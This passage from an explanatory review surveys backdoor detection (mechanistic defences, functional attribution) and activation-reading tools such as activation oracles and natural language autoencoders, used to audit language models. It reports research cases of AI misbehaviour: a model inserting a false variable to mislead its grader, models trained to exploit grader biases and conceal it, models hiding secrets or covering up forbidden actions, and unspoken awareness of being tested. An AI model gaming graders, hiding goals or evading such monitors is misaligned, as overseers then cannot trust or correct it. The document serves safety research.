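Christiano and colleagues give an example of a defence for decision trees that involves no learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has only polynomially many leaves, the defender can follow the suspect input to its leaf and report a trigger if the leaf is unusually deep.

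To see why this works, suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most one answer in a trillion. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the altered tree, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. At most one input in a trillion can do so, which means the two depths must add up to at least 40. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching depth 20 in a tree with 1,000 leaves. The trigger was chosen at random, so its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly shallower than that, and its leaf in the altered tree must then be deeper than 20. A defender who flags every input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more will therefore almost always be right.

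This defence takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses the way the tree reaches its answer. Similar defences may be hard to find for other functions. Thomas Read found a formula, built from simple logical operations, that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. Yet on random inputs, every operation receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. Checking each operation for a rare combination would find nothing, although rewriting the formula in another form exposes the rare case. A detector that examines a network's parts one at a time could miss a backdoor in the same way.

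### Disturbing the weights

Most practical detectors look for unusual activations, often using Mahalanobis distance. People who conceal a backdoor can defeat these detectors. Keenan and colleagues instead compare how small changes to the weights affect new and trusted answers, a method they call functional attribution.

The method makes 1,000 to 2,000 small changes to the trained weights. Each step moves the weights a little towards better performance on some trusted examples, pulls them back towards their original values, and adds random noise. After each step, the researchers record the network's loss on a separate group of trusted examples and on the new input. The loss is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The right answer for the new input is unknown, so the researchers use the answer the network gave before they changed its weights. They flag the new input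 if, across these steps, its loss correlates only weakly with the loss on the trusted examples.

The losses in this table are invented:

| Photograph | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cat with the checkerboard | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

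If the network recognises both aeroplanes by their wings, a change that weakens its wing detector raises both losses. The cat's label depends on the checkerboard, so its loss follows a different pattern. Keenan and colleagues use correlation because losses on triggered inputs tend to vary more, which would distort a plain covariance.

### Flat and sharp directions

The theoretical argument for the method is based on the difference between sharp directions in the weights, where movement quickly raises the loss on the trusted examples, and flat directions, where it has little effect. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would interfere with normal performance, and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. Keenan and colleagues conclude that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions.

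Let *gᵢ* be how strongly the loss on a trusted example responds to a small change in direction *i*, and *hᵢ* the same for the new input. The covariance of the two losses is then roughly

Σ *gᵢhᵢ* / (*βλᵢ* + *γ*), summed over all directions,

where *λᵢ* is the sharpness of the direction, and *β* and *γ* are settings that control the size of the changes. If the trusted example responds only in sharp directions and the new input only in flat ones, every product *gᵢhᵢ* is zero, and so is the covariance.

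Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks, which don't separate this cleanly. They checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that reads handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared size of the response to clean images. For images with the trigger, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. They had trained this network on clean images before adding the backdoor in a second stage, which may have made the two mechanisms unusually separate.

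### Results on images and text

For images, Keenan and colleagues used a standard collection of backdoored networks. They measured defence effectiveness, which is

(reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% while lowering accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.94. With triggers in 5% of the training images, the best version of functional attribution that judges each image on its own averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, while the next best method averaged 0.83. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. For methods that check inputs, the researchers chose whichever threshold gave the highest score, which requires knowing which test images contain the trigger.

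They also fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to give a fixed hostile reply when the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger was usually a short tag, but in one test it was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs and, for comparison, includes the best of four detectors that use activations.

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Best detector using activations | Functional attribution |
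|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.83 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, user's job | 16,384 | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, concealed backdoor | 16,384 | 0.91 | 1.000 |

These scores are impressive next to those of the other detectors, but the language tests are a weak stand-in for tampering because the triggered reply is nothing like a normal one. The researchers also scored only the cases in which the model behaved as intended, so a simple search for the hostile sentence would have got a perfect AUROC. The image tests are closer to the vault in this respect, because the network gives the triggered images a label that it also gives to ordinary photographs. In the last row, the concealment was aimed at a detector that uses activations, and concealment aimed at functional attribution itself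 would be a harder test.

### Cost, trusted examples and other anomalies

Functional attribution is slow because the network must process each input again after every change to the weights. On one H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. An image took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 weight changes, and 250 changes worked almost as well on the images the researchers examined. They suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution on the inputs it flags.

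In one image test, the method still reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images for comparison. But it needs more trusted examples to guide the changes to the weights. The image tests used at least 2,500 of these, and the language tests used 4,096, plus 313 for comparison. The method also did worse when 5% of the comparison images contained the trigger it was supposed to detect. The AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Comparison images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

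The evidence beyond backdoors is weaker. On a standard test of detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, the method's best AUROC was 0.865, while simply comparing each image with the nearest training examples scored 0.906. The method detected four kinds of deliberately manipulated images with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98, but only on one network and when it could compare all the test images with one another. When it could compare all the test prompts in the same way, it perfectly separated Alice's prompts from Bob's in a quirky model that judges sums. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so the method may have responded to the name.

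### Planted triggers and real tampering

Most of this evidence comes from mechanisms that someone added to a network on purpose, and these seem to be partly separate from the rest of its computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored language models, the trigger words mostly drew information from one another, and the rest of the prompt drew little from them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is separate from the direction that normally represents the language, and probes still classify the text as English.

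Tampering in the vault would probably be much less separate from normal operation than a hidden trigger is. The same search produces honest plans and fakes, and the same predictor forecasts the footage for both, using the same knowledge of light, cameras and thieves. If someone disturbed the weights that represent how cameras work, the forecasts for a guarded diamond and for a false image would both get worse. Their losses might rise and fall together, in which case functional attribution would not flag the fake. The argument from flat directions doesn't help here, because it applies only when the hidden mechanism can change without affecting normal performance.

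Bullwinkel and colleagues' results partly support this worry. The separation was clearest when the trigger produced a fixed sentence. It was weaker when the trigger made the model write insecure code, because the model still had to use the rest of the prompt to decide what to write. A plan to deceive cameras depends on even more context, including where the cameras are and what people expect to see.

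Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems also rely on the attacker having to use a random trigger, whereas nothing similar restricts a model that behaves well only during training. Such a model might attack when it reasons that it can succeed. The winning defender learns the function again from examples, which might also reproduce the problem, since learning created the deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues think a defence that recognised how the model works out whether it is in training would be more likely to carry over to such models, but they have few examples of mechanistic defences.

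Erik Jenner and collaborators add, in a post about practical research on anomaly detection, that researchers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might misbehave for the first time when it matters. Fine-tuning on trusted data can remove some backdoors, but it makes little sense against a scheming model if the trusted data is more of its normal training data. They suggest that manipulated inputs, or cases where a pattern the model relied on no longer holds, may be better tests.

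Backdoors are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. A detector that misses a separate, planted mechanism is unlikely to catch tampering that shares most of its machinery with honest planning. Even a detector that catches every planted trigger may still miss that kind of tampering. Christiano thought backdoors were much more artificial than the distinctions that matter in the vault. He thought a more natural test would use behaviour that ordinary models already produce in more than one way.

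## Translating a model's activations into statements

A probe detects only the property its designers trained it on, and an anomaly detector gives only a score. The reporter in the vault example, by contrast, had to answer questions in ordinary language. Several groups now train language models to answer such questions by reading another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for general use, called an activation oracle.

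### Putting a question to an activation

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations at one layer. This gives one vector, or list of numbers, for each token (a word or part of a word). The oracle's prompt contains the layer's number, a question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and a question:

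Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length as *h*:

*h* → *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|.

If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, for example, *v* shrinks to a twentieth of its length but keeps its direction. The rest of the oracle then processes the sum as it would any other token's activation.

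The oracle learns to use these vectors from about a million examples. In some, the original model has been told to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle has to answer questions about how that model behaves. In others, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. In the rest, it has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. These examples need no labels, so they can come from any text. For a model with 8 billion weights, the training takes about ten hours on one GPU.

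In nearly all these examples, someone who read the text could work out a good answer. An oracle can therefore do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from it, much as the human simulator answers from the footage. Researchers call this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on one common group of tests, a language model that saw only the text did at least as well as the methods that read activations. High scores on such tests are therefore not evidence that an oracle can find anything the text doesn't reveal.

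### Models with a secret

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also used models that Cywiński and colleagues trained in 2025 to use a secret without revealing it. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints towards a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. Other versions answer as if the user were a particular gender, but deny having any information about it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows extra, encoded instructions in its prompt and conceals them.

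The researchers recorded activations from prompts that didn't contain the secret in readable form and asked the oracle one direct question. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The figures were 59% and 52% for the encoded instructions, and the oracle also did better on gender.

The secret-word result is good evidence against text inversion, because the prompt gives a reader no reason to guess "moon". The oracle couldn't have memorized the word during training either, because it learned only from the original Gemma, before anyone trained the secret into the other versions.

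Cywiński and colleagues had also tried to get the secrets without reading activations, by letting the models continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle did at least as well as the best of these methods on two of the three tasks, but worse on the third.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a name. When asked for the person's favourite food or sport, oracles for the three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for copies of the models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The openly available models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned. This may be partly because a name alone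 doesn't make a model represent all the facts about a person.

When an oracle can't find an answer, it usually guesses, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest asking the same question several times. In their version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of those. Out of 1,000 cases, an overseer would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534.

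This works because an oracle guessing at a secret word tends to guess differently each time. It would help less where the context suggests one obvious wrong answer, as when a camera shows a fake diamond, because the oracle might give that answer ten times in a row.

Bauer and colleagues also tried to make oracles less vague and less likely to make things up, two faults that Jakkli and colleagues had criticised in March 2026. Their largest gain came from new training questions. A language model splits a record of the original model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle must answer using only the activations from the first part. This and other changes raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still often make things up, and in many settings people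 could learn as much by reading the original model's written reasoning.

### Translations that another model can reverse

Any method that trains on questions and answers needs cases where researchers have the right answer. Researchers at Anthropic avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction *ĥ*. The closer *ĥ* is to *h*, the higher the reward. They measure success as

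1 − average |*h* − *ĥ*|² / average |*h* − *h̄*|²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Some winners of the 2022 prize contest had proposed much the same thing, and the organisers objected that a reporter could pass on the information in a hidden code. Something like this happened in early experiments, when the text in some runs turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by first training both copies on readable summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8, and the text stayed readable. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its paragraphs and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information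 seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

An overseer can use these translations without having to think of the right question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such case, Russian appeared in the translations long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but not the answer.

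Another case is close to measurement tampering. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable at the top stating that the script contained none. Its written output did not explain why. The translations described the variable as a way to mislead whoever or whatever would grade the script.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

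Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its earlier aim of fully explaining how a network works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey also considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to use their translations in future checks of models before release, but advised scepticism about individual factual claims in them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a year before Anthropic's update.

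One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, including cases where models tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model represented when it acted.

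The computation required limits how widely the full method can be used. Translating each activation takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to translate every token of a record longer than about 10,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer to identify the concepts an activation represents. It can't state how those concepts are related, but it also has much less capacity to produce a made-up account.

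### Reading the activations or guessing from the context

The translations of the macro case may well be right, but any careful reader could have reached the same conclusion from the script alone, because a false statement that no macro was used looks like a trick when it is placed where a grader will see it. The same doubt applied to the reporter in the vault, which could be a direct translator or a human simulator.

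Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to expect something closer to a direct translator. The translating copy sees only one activation at a time, so it has less to draw inferences from than a reader of the whole text. Its reward also depends on the activation, not on whether people find the translation convincing. But the translator was first trained on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read a piece of text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it, so the translator started out imitating a plausible reader. Later training moved it away from this only as far as that improved the reconstruction. On one text-classification test, the later training raised the accuracy of Opus 4.6's translator only from 83% to 86%.

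Translators do produce false claims. Given a passage on Korean history, one wrote that the text mentioned a particular royal chronicle, which it didn't. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the translations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a translation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers could check all these claims against the text, but they had no such record for claims about what the model was thinking.

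Researchers can test a claim about the model's thinking by editing the claim and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and used the second copy to turn the original and edited translations back into activations. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

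In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made odd numbers much more common, and a random edit of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence than the couplet, because the edit didn't contain the model's new answer. Still, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

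These experiments show that the translations correspond to something the model uses, but not that the translator found it by reading the activations. A reader could also guess the rhyme or notice the reward in the instructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any of the 50 translations referred to a test. On ordinary coding work, this happened in 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

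When the researchers rewrote evaluation questions to resemble real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same. A human simulator would produce this result too, because a conversational question about a laboratory measurement looks less like an exam than one with four lettered options. The researchers also altered the model's activations while it worked on the original questions. The translations mentioned tests more often when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested, and less often when they subtracted it. This experiment separates the two explanations better because the questions stayed the same, though the model's responses could change. But the direction came from comparing a prompt about being tested with one that wasn't, so the translator may only have detected the topic of testing.

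The most ambitious test was an audit of a model with a hidden aim. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the models that grade AI systems during training, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved strangely. Using the translations, some of which named the Oxford study, the agent could do so without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

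However, the translator was itself a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the invented study. Its mention of the study might have come from those weights, triggered by a typical piece of behaviour, even if the activation contained no information about the study. The secret-word test doesn't have this weakness. But the weights can't be the whole explanation, because translators for a later layer described particular biases but not the grading models behind them, and earlier work had also failed to find the concept of those grading models at later layers. Whether the information came from the activation or the translator's weights may matter little to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the audited model either way, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a model was using that knowledge when it took a particular action.

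A question gives an oracle an extra cue for guessing. If someone asks whether the model represented the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their translators into oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions changed scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle was asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and it invented an explanation about how memorable brand names are.

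Some of these errors are easy to correct. Bauer and colleagues found that certain oracles answered "no" to almost any question about sycophancy, which made them right only half the time. But "yes" was still relatively more likely when it was the right answer, with an AUROC of 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asking again with the two options swapped, and averaging the results to cancel out a preference for the last option. Neither correction would expose an oracle that consistently answers as a plausible reader would.

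A sharper test would use cases where the text points to the wrong answer and researchers have good evidence of what the model represents, as with Bob's questions in the quirky models. The secret-word test doesn't cover such cases, because the text gives a reader no basis for any answer. In the vault, a reader has good reason to give a false answer, and a translator that normally combines the activations with what is plausible might give the plausible answer even when the activations contradict it. Correct answers during training don't rule this out, as the 2026 impossibility theorem implies.

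A translation can also omit information that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and examines oracles that fine-tuning has left with blind spots for particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. In an evaluation that tempts Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the translations showed this suspicion. Even translations taken at tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. An overseer who searched only the translations would have missed suspicions the model had stated openly.
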